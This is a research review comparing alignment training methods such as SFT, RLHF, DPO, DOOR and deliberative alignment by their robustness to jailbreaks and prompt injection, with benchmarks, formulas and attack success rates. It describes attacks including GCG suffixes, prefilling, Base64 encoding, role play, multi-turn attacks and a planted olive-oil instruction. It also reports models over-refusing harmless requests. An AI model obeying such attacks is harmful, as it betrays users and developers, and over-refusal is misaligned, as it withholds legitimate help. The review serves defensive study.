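# Which alignment training methods make language models robust to adversarial prompts

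## Adversarial prompts, safety training and how robustness is measured

Companies that offer a large language model to the public train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. This safety training is one part of alignment training, the broader effort to make a model behave as its developers and users intend. Safety training works fairly well on plainly worded requests, but less well on adversarial prompts, which are inputs that a person has written or a computer has optimised to make a model act against its training.

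In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. They sent each model 264 hazardous prompts, first unaltered and then disguised using eleven known attacks. On average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The starting figure is high partly because the team kept only prompts that had drawn unsafe replies from at least two of twelve models in an earlier screening. The effect of the attacks varied widely between models. Among the three models with 31 billion weights or fewer, the share of unsafe replies rose by about 21 percentage points, while three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it.

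Size may explain some of that, but three small models are too few to tell. In *HarmBench*, an older comparison of 33 models, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families, and large differences between the families. They concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ it computes a probability $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$ for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens is therefore a product,

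$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1}),$$

and each factor depends on everything before it, including the model's own opening words. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built an attack on this fact: a model that begins with a few tokens of agreement tends to carry on and comply. Between input and prediction, the model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for it. These numbers are the activations, and some training methods act on them directly.

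Language models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from the internet and some of it is objectionable, so the model also picks up harmful knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate example replies, including refusals, written by people or other models. The next stage is training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model that has learned human preferences scores the model's own replies, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate scoring model.

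Models that write out their reasoning before answering also go through SFT and reinforcement learning. In *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe SFT as giving such a model an initial tendency towards good behaviour, and reinforcement learning as exposing it to malicious prompts and strengthening the safe replies. These later stages change which replies are likely, but none is designed to erase what the model learned in pretraining. Zou and colleagues regard them as after-the-fact repair of a model that can already produce harmful text.

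### Who attacks, and with what access

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. For example, if a model has learned not to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics, a user might ask for a story in which a character sings one of those songs in full. In a prompt injection, lower-priority text contains instructions meant to override the ones the model should follow. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a recipe page where the owner has hidden a line telling AI readers to praise a brand of olive oil.

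Wallace and colleagues call this kind of injection indirect, because a third party plants the text. In a direct injection, the user types text meant to override the application developer's instructions. Model developers try to stop both by teaching models an instruction hierarchy, in which the application developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything that a tool or web page returns. The right response to an injection also differs from the right response to a jailbreak. A model that reads the olive-oil line should ignore it and finish summarising the recipe, so a model that refused everything would pass a jailbreak test but fail to give the user the summary.

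*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers by their access to the model. White-box attackers have the weights and activations and can compute gradients, which show how a small change of input would alter the output. Black-box attackers can only send prompts, and they get back either the text alone or the text with the probabilities of its tokens. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it.

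A few attacks recur in the evidence. Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses white-box access to search for a string of tokens that, when added after a request, makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) presents PAIR, which needs only black-box access and uses a second language model to repeatedly rewrite the prompt based on the target's reply and a judgment of that reply. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), by Hughes, Price and colleagues, introduced Best-of-N, which sends randomly altered copies of a request until one succeeds. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation.

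Human testers have been especially good at multi-turn attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes per attempt against four defences, all built on a small Llama 3 model from Meta. The testers' success rate was more than 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated, single-turn attacks. Automated attackers have improved since. In scenarios from a public competition, OpenAI's GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, found more working prompt injections than human testers had.

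### From a reply to a success rate

A robustness score needs a list of forbidden behaviours, an attack, the model's replies and a judge. HarmBench supplies 510 behaviours, from cybercrime to harassment. An attack $g$ turns a behaviour $y$ into test prompts $x_1, \ldots, x_N$. The model $f$ answers each with up to $T$ tokens, and a classifier $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The attack success rate (ASR) is the mean:

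$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big).$$

A lower attack success rate means a safer model. Many papers use the term for the share of behaviours on which an attack succeeds, rather than the share of attempts that succeed, and the two figures can differ widely.

Much of the difficulty sits in the judge. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt as a success, even when the code that the model writes would not run, because they want to separate a model's willingness from its skill. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, take nearly the opposite line. They had tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, for an attack that merely translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and had got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Their benchmark of 313 forbidden prompts therefore grades how useful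 a reply is:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. Human labellers rated a sample of replies on the same scale. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases scored those replies 0.48 too high on average, and the StrongREJECT judge 0.01 too high. HarmBench's classifier was also only 0.01 too high, which suggests that the two criteria part company less often in practice than on paper.

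*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. The harmless ones test for over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. The paper also compares six judges with a panel of three experts. Agreement with the experts ranged from 56% for phrase-matching to 90.7% for a larger Llama 3 model with a prompt written for the task. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

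Measured robustness depends on the kind of attack as much as on the judge. A static attack comes from a fixed set not tailored to the defence under test, such as prompts that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attack is tailored to the defence, usually with feedback from the defended model. Worst-case ASR counts a behaviour as broken if any attack in a set succeeds on it. Li and colleagues pooled six automated attacks this way to compare them with their human testers. Chao and colleagues point out that replaying attacks found on an undefended model gives only a lower bound on the worst case, and Nasr and colleagues argue that only strong adaptive attacks give convincing evidence of robustness.

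### Why published rates do not form a ranking

Three groups measured GCG's success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model from 2023, and got results from 3% to 84%, though the model's training was the same each time. Zou and colleagues reported 56% when they optimised a separate suffix for each behaviour, and 84% when they tried one shared suffix on new behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues got 31.8%. Chao and colleagues got 3%, and attributed their low figure mainly to harder behaviours and a stricter judge.

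The number of attempts can change the figure even more. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. A request that works once in a hundred times will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a study that reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG, because its own attack could use the best of 392 sampled replies to each request while GCG got one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. That figure probably overstates the danger because, as the paper documents, the borrowed list of "harmful" requests included questions such as how adult websites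 run their subscriptions.

Using HarmBench's requests, Hughes and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often with more attempts. A single plain attempt got a harmful reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, on 0.6% of requests. The rate rose to 41% with 100 altered copies of each request and 78% with 10,000. Single-attempt ASR is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can easily retry. For many models, the curve roughly followed $-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$, where $N$ is the number of copies and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. Results from the first 1,000 copies predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of under five percentage points.

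Judges can distort a comparison even when they are equally accurate on both sides of it. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that a judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. But the judge scores the systems at 46% and 60%. These scores result if the judge catches 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

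Real judges can be much worse. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that three chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of harmful replies, while a dedicated classifier caught 97% but flagged too many safe ones. Maple and colleagues found that language-model judges tended instead to call safe replies unsafe, so no single correction works for all judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that repeated sampling can compound the problem, because an attacker who generates many candidates can accumulate the judge's false positives. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by reading every flagged reply themselves.

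Smaller choices in how a test is run also affect ASR. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates before its reply is judged can shift ASR by up to 30% under phrase-matching judges, and called comparisons across earlier papers "effectively meaningless". *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the chat template and the choice of attacking model all change the result. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published rates. One reason they give is that some researchers count any reply that does not refuse as a success, while others require a real attempt or a fulfilled request.

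Comparisons within one study are more reliable, provided that only the training changes and the behaviours, attack, number of tries and judge stay the same. Even then, a gap of a few points may come from the judge, since training that changes how a model words its refusals can also change how often the judge misreads them. Some studies are not designed for such comparisons. Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack they thought most likely to break each defence, and they warn that their rates are not necessarily comparable across defences.

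Researchers disagree about which training to rely on. Some think fine-tuning on refusals and preferences is enough if developers do it well. Others favour training models to reason about safety before they answer, training them on attacks found by search during training, building refusal into the activations, or teaching models to treat a disguised request as they treat the plain one. Sceptics doubt that any training withstands a determined attacker. The disagreement is about whether a gain in robustness survives an attacker who adapts to it, whether it goes deeper than surface patterns, and how many harmless requests the model refuses as a result.

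## The view that fine-tuning on refusals and preferences is enough

The case for ordinary safety training begins with its success on undisguised requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, sent 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. GPT-4 complied with one and Claude with none. Small teams can get similar results. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B without safety training, which gave harmful replies to about 70% of undisguised requests. SFT on 20,000 examples, 4,000 of them about safety, cut that to 17%, and a round of DPO then cut it to 2.5%.

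These methods are also fairly cheap, and developers already use them to make models helpful. On this view, a successful jailbreak exposes a gap in the training data, which developers can fill by adding examples. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. The most effective of those attacks worked on GPT-4 for 75% of requests.

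### What the three objectives reward

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. SFT minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the example reply, $y_{<t}$ is the part before that token, and $T$ is the reply's length. The loss falls as the model gives each token of the example a higher probability.

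In RLHF, where the model writes its own replies, training maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the score from the separate model of human preferences, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's replies have drifted from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's replies, and it is zero when the two models agree. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this drift.

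DPO uses triples of a prompt $x$, a better reply $y^s$ (for safety training, a refusal) and a worse reply $y^h$ (a harmful answer). Let $r(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed a reply's probability. DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log r(y^s) - \beta\log r(y^h)\big)\Big],$$

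where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ now controls how strongly the loss responds to a gap between the two replies.

For example, take a single harmful request and set $\beta = 0.5$. Suppose that the reference model gives the refusal a probability of 0.20, the harmful answer 0.40, and all other replies together 0.40. (Real replies have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.69$. If training raises the refusal to 0.30 and lowers the harmful answer to 0.10, the loss becomes

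$$-\log\sigma\left(0.5\left[\log\frac{0.30}{0.20} - \log\frac{0.10}{0.40}\right]\right) = -\log\sigma(0.5\log 6) = 0.34.$$

Now suppose instead that the probability of the refusal falls to 0.15 and that of the harmful answer to 0.05, while the total probability of all other replies rises to 0.80. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.125. The first is again six times the second, so the loss is still 0.34, even though the model has become less likely to refuse.

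All three formulas average over a fixed collection of prompts. None has a term for an attacker who reads the model's reply and rewrites $x$ until the attack works. In RLHF, the model generates new replies during training, but the prompts still come from $\mathcal{D}$. Developers can add known attacks to $\mathcal{D}$, which lowers the average loss on those attacks. But the model can have a low average loss and still fail on a few rare prompts, any one of which is enough for an attacker.

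### Two explanations for why it fails

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two goals conflict with the third. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it has never learned to refuse.

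They trace the first cause to the objective itself. The RLHF objective for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-4, included both a KL penalty and a term for predicting ordinary text, so training had to trade safety against them. The formula above shows how an attacker could exploit this. The replies that maximise it follow

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

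Suppose the reward model scores a refusal 5 points higher than a harmful answer and $\beta = 1$. Training then divides the odds of the harmful answer by $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model was equally likely to give either reply, the harmful answer ends up with less than 1% of their combined probability. But if an attacker finds a wording for which the reference model is 100 times likelier to comply than to refuse, the harmful answer keeps about 40%. This assumes the reward model still detects the harm in the new wording. If it doesn't, the harmful answer keeps a larger share.

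The direct evidence for competing objectives is suggestive but limited. When one attack told GPT-4 to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, it complied with 22% of the 32 requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting. Another attack banned the words usually used to refuse and succeeded on 25%, while a version with the rules reversed never succeeded. These are differences of only five and eight replies. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the training of either company's models, and they acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect.

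Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct test in *Safety Instincts*, because they varied the KL penalty in their own reinforcement learning run. With $\beta = 0.0001$, their model resisted 99.7% of attacks but scored 5.6 points lower on a set of hard reasoning tasks. With $\beta = 0.001$, it resisted 99.1% and kept its abilities. With $\beta = 0.01$, it resisted only 93.6%. The conflict is therefore real, but a well-chosen penalty largely removes it on a fixed set of attacks.

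The clearest case of mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken* involves Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. GPT-4 complied with 34% of Base64-encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and less capable model, complied with 3%, and most of its other replies showed that it could not read the request. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it had learned to read Base64, but its safety training did not cover that ability.

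Newer models show a similar gap between languages. When Hu and colleagues tested Meta's own safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, it gave harmful replies to 3.4% of plain requests in English and 21.4% of those in other languages. After they trained the older Llama-2-7B with DPO, the rates were 6.6% and 26.4%. But the gap is not inevitable. After the same training, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had rates of 2.5% in English and 1.8% in other languages.

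*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the second explanation with compound attacks. It reports support for the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can still succeed when combined. The causes are still not settled, however. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis and considers the reasons particular attacks succeed still poorly understood.

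*Jailbroken* is evidence against the idea that developers can make a model robust by patching one gap after another. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4, and at least one worked on Claude v1.3, even though Claude had resisted every role-play attack. On 317 new requests, trying just three of the attacks was enough to break GPT-4 on 96% and Claude on 99%. Claude also refused a harmless request written in one of the role-play formats, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the format more than the harmful content.

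### What DPO does to a refusal

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that part of the trouble lies in DPO's loss and that developers can fix it. They point to two flaws. The first is that learning slows too early. With $r$ as in the DPO loss, each update carries the weight

$$\frac{r(y^h)^\beta}{r(y^s)^\beta + r(y^h)^\beta}.$$

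In the example above, the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.29 once the two factors differ sixfold. At a hundredfold difference it would be 0.09, and the model would have almost stopped learning from this pair, even if it still seldom refused.

The second flaw is that DPO does not control the probability of replies outside the pair. It can rise at the expense of the refusal, as in the second outcome of the example. Zhao and colleagues saw something like this when a reply already had a harmful beginning. Their DPO-trained model then gave refusal words a lower probability than the original model did.

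Their remedy, which they call DOOR, separates the two jobs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta\big(y^s \mid x\oplus y^h_{<k}\big) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\log r(y^h)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is SFT on refusals, except that the model sees the request followed by ($\oplus$) the start of a harmful answer, cut off at a random point $k$, and must learn to break off and refuse. The second term makes the harmful answer less likely. The push towards the refusal no longer fades as the gap grows. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens that turn a reply into a refusal, such as "cannot".

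The team trained Llama-3-8B in several ways and attacked each version. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply. AutoDAN uses a genetic search to find adversarial prompts that read like ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues report these attack success rates:

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
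| SFT, including harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

The largest gains were against prefilling, which the added harmful openings imitate. The gains were smaller against GCG and AutoDAN, which also try to get the model to start a harmful reply. SFT and DPO barely helped against multi-turn attacks, and the team suggests that this is because the training data contained no long conversations. That explanation fits the view that better data is the answer, but the team did not test it by adding long conversations. A model whose training acted on its activations did much better in the same multi-turn test, at 21.3%.

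DPO also raised the model's refusal rate in a test for over-refusal from 40.9% to 45.6%. On a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, it cut accuracy in a common-sense test from 53.6% to 47.8%. DPO mainly changed the first few tokens of replies, a pattern researchers call shallow alignment.

### Scores on fixed sets of jailbreaks

Hu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these methods on disguised requests. They used SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm and includes 20 rewordings of each request, with techniques such as slang, appeals to authority or logic, ciphers and other languages. The table gives the average attack success rate over the 20 rewordings.

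| Base model | No safety training | Safety SFT | Safety SFT with reasoning | Safety SFT, then DPO | Alignment-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.3% | 26.0% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.0% | 9.2% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.4% | 30.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

The last column shows the team's own method. The model first learns to write out why a request is or is not harmful. A judge then scores the reasoning and the final answer separately, and the DPO loss gives more weight to whichever part differs more in harmfulness between the better and the worse reply. About 15% of the unsafe outputs had sound reasoning with an unsafe answer, or the reverse, and ordinary DPO does not weight the two parts separately.

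On three of the four models, though, ordinary DPO already achieves most of the improvement. The remaining gap may also be partly due to the training data, since the new method trained on prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of synthetic jailbreaks, while the ordinary DPO run used preference data from another source. In a separate check on Llama-3.1-8B that used the same data for both, the new method still did better.

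These averages look better than they should, because many of the rewordings are weak attacks on small models. Without any safety training, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to about 70% of plain requests but to only 39% of reworded ones. It gave almost no harmful replies to enciphered requests, most likely because it could not read them. The rewordings are also a static attack. Hu and colleagues did not test for over-refusal either. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, which could have taught the model to tell the two apart, but the team trained only on the harmful prompts.

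They also tested what refusals depend on. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, they switched off the components that best distinguished right from wrong answers to common-sense questions. Accuracy on those questions fell from 41% to 24%, while the share of safe replies on the safety test fell only from 100% to 99.6%. They conclude that the model refuses by recognising surface features rather than by working out why a request is harmful. The harmful requests in this test were plain ones, so the result shows only that refusing such requests takes little reasoning.

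Differences in training data probably explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Zhao and colleagues, who found SFT better than DPO against prefilling. In Zhao's experiment, the SFT data included the harmful openings that prefilling attacks use. In Hu's, it included only requests followed by refusals, and DPO was added as a stage after SFT. Neither result shows that one loss always produces more robust models than the other.

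Shen and colleagues got the highest scores with a method that uses reinforcement learning without human labels or a reward model. They noticed that safety-trained models are more confident when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply with it. They therefore reward the model for confidence, measured by how much it concentrates its probability on a few next tokens, averaged over the reply. The model writes four replies to each prompt, and training reinforces the most confident one.

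Across 20 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of attempts that the model resisted from 84.3% to 99.1%. DPO reached 98.2%, SFT 88.3% and RLHF 87.8%. SFT also lowered another model's score on a mathematics test, with Qwen2.5-7B falling from 77.6% to 31.8%. A stricter comparison of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning comes from TARS, a method that trains models to reason about safety.

For most of these tests, the team started with only 100 requests, wrote the attack prompts against Llama-3.1-8B and reused them on the other models. They also ran three attacks directly against each trained model. The two Llama models resisted all attempts by GCG and by a random search, but the two Qwen models resisted only 71% to 89% of the random search attempts. Models trained with SFT resisted 46% to 70% of these direct attacks. Nobody designed an attack around the confidence reward, and the tests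 included no multi-turn attacks, human attackers or models above 8 billion parameters.

The reward does not measure harm, so confidently refusing a harmless question can score as well as confidently refusing a dangerous one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that longer training made models refuse some harmless questions. They stopped training after 30 steps to limit this, but report no dedicated test of over-refusal.

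### Prompt injection as a preference

Prompt injection may suit preference training better, because the developer knows exactly which reply is wrong. StruQ and SecAlign allow a comparison between SFT and preference training. Both methods use special markers to separate the user's instruction from outside text, and both remove any imitation of those markers from the outside text. StruQ uses SFT to train the model to imitate a reply that ignores an instruction injected into the data. SecAlign uses DPO, with the reply to the real instruction as the preferred one and the reply to the injected instruction as the rejected one.

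*SecAlign* (2024) describes how to build these pairs automatically. The method takes an ordinary training example and inserts an instruction from another example into its data. In one case, the description of a programming task ends with an unrelated question about dinosaurs. The model should write the program and ignore the question. No human needs to judge the replies, because the better one is always the one that follows the original instruction and ignores the inserted one. The method adds 90% of the injected instructions this way, and the rest also imitate the format of a finished exchange.

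According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), both methods cut the success of hand-written injections to nearly zero, but only SecAlign did so against stronger attacks that use optimisation, such as GCG. This is probably because SFT only raises the probability of the right reply, whereas DPO also directly penalises the wrong one. The weakness that Zhao and colleagues found in DPO may also matter less here, because the model mainly has to avoid replying to the injected instruction.

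Still, these results come from attacks that existed before the defence. *May I have your Attention?* itself describes how to break fine-tuned defences of this kind with attacks that exploit the model's architecture. Other researchers have since tested SecAlign's successor against adaptive attackers.

### Whether larger models are safer anyway

In 2024, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested whether increasing model size makes models more robust without safety training. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* describes experiments on Pythia models, a family that differs mainly in size. The researchers turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, then used GCG to make them err. Larger models tended to do better, but chance differences in training could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes that of a tenfold increase.

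The full study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), tested Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion, and found the same unevenness. On film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On spam, it was higher against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Results were more consistent for the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which have had safety training. Each larger model, from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, was harder to jailbreak. Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from the same amount of safety training.

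In newer studies, larger models gave fewer unsafe replies than smaller ones in some model families and more in others. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, wrapped harmful requests in published jailbreak templates and sent them to twelve models. The success rate fell from 70.8% on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 51.2% at 7 billion weights and 12.6% at 72 billion, and it fell similarly across Llama models. But *SSP-Bench* (2026) found the reverse in Google's Gemma-3 family, where the share of unsafe replies rose from 6.2% at 1 billion weights to 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger Gemma models often gave an ethical warning and then answered in full.

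Pal's figures also suggest that size helps less under attack than it seems to. The templates multiplied the odds of a harmful reply by 6 to 18 for every model, large or small. The large models ended up safer mainly because they gave harmful replies to plain requests less often to begin with. Part of that difference may be due to the set-up, since Pal ran the small models in compressed form on a local machine and used the large ones through online services.

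Across model families, size and general ability predict little about robustness. Pal found that attacks succeeded less often against Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights) than against Mixtral-8x7B (47 billion). *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found no link between size and robustness in seven models of 3 to 14 billion weights. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on jailbreaks that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, Davies reported that capability test scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and credited the gains to engineering effort. Those safeguards can include filters outside the model, so the figure does not isolate the effect of training.

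Two public competitions on AI agents, which are models that act through tools, had similar results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found little or no consistent link between capability and robustness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance ($r = -0.31$, $p = 0.3$). Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were more robust, with attacks succeeding 0.5% of the time on Opus, 1.0% on Sonnet and 1.3% on Haiku. But the competition's organisers concluded that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

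It is hard to say more than that about model size alone. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that most studies compare only two to five model sizes or mix several model families, that many stop at 70 billion parameters, and that they define safety in different ways.

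## The view that models should learn to reason about safety

GPT-4 could read requests in Base64 but had not learned to refuse them. One proposed remedy is to have a model think before it answers, so that it can restate a disguised request in plain words and treat it like any other plain request. If this works, developers do not need to collect examples of every disguise.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the best-known statement of this view, describes how the company trained o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI attributed jailbreaks and over-refusal partly to ordinary safety training, which made models answer at once, without working through borderline cases, and infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples. In one test, a user enciphered a request and told o1 to answer without showing the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, noted that the user wanted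 to avoid the police, and checked this against OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour. It then refused.

### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but given no safety training. For each training prompt, it puts the relevant part of its written safety rules into the system prompt, and the model reasons about them and replies. A second model with access to the rules scores the results, and OpenAI discards the low-scoring ones. It then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples.

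Let $x$ be the prompt, $s$ the text of the rules, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the reply. The examples come from $\pi_0(z, y \mid x, s)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, but fine-tuning minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)\big],$$

where $s$ no longer appears. The reasoning still refers to the rules, so the model can predict it well only by learning what the rules say. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewards good replies, and the model with access to the rules again does the scoring.

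Deliberative alignment differs from RLHF and from Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which an AI model judges replies against written principles. Those methods use written rules only to label or rank replies, so the rules never appear in the model's training data. Deliberative alignment also needs no human-written reasoning or replies.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting StrongREJECT jailbreaks while still answering questions from XSTest that look risky but are safe to answer. But o1 differed from those models in far more than its safety training, and the jailbreaks were a static attack.

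### Later tests of reasoning models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) applied about 20 known jailbreak techniques to each of 60 forbidden questions. Four reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, were generally robust, though each failed a few times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason before answering, failed much more often. OpenAI's staff checked replies by hand and found that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between the two companies' reasoning models, but not the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

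Another test was less favourable to reasoning. The models acted as mathematics tutors and had to guide a simulated student without revealing the answer, even when the student tried to talk them into it. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did better than Opus 4 with it. That result may partly reflect other differences between the two models, but OpenAI also reported that the Claude models did better without reasoning in one jailbreak scenario.

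OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) allows a closer comparison, because it gives results for two versions of each model. The Thinking version reasons at length, and the Instant version answers with little or no reasoning. The scores below are percentages, and higher is safer.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | 97.6% | 95.9% | 87.8% | 97.5% |
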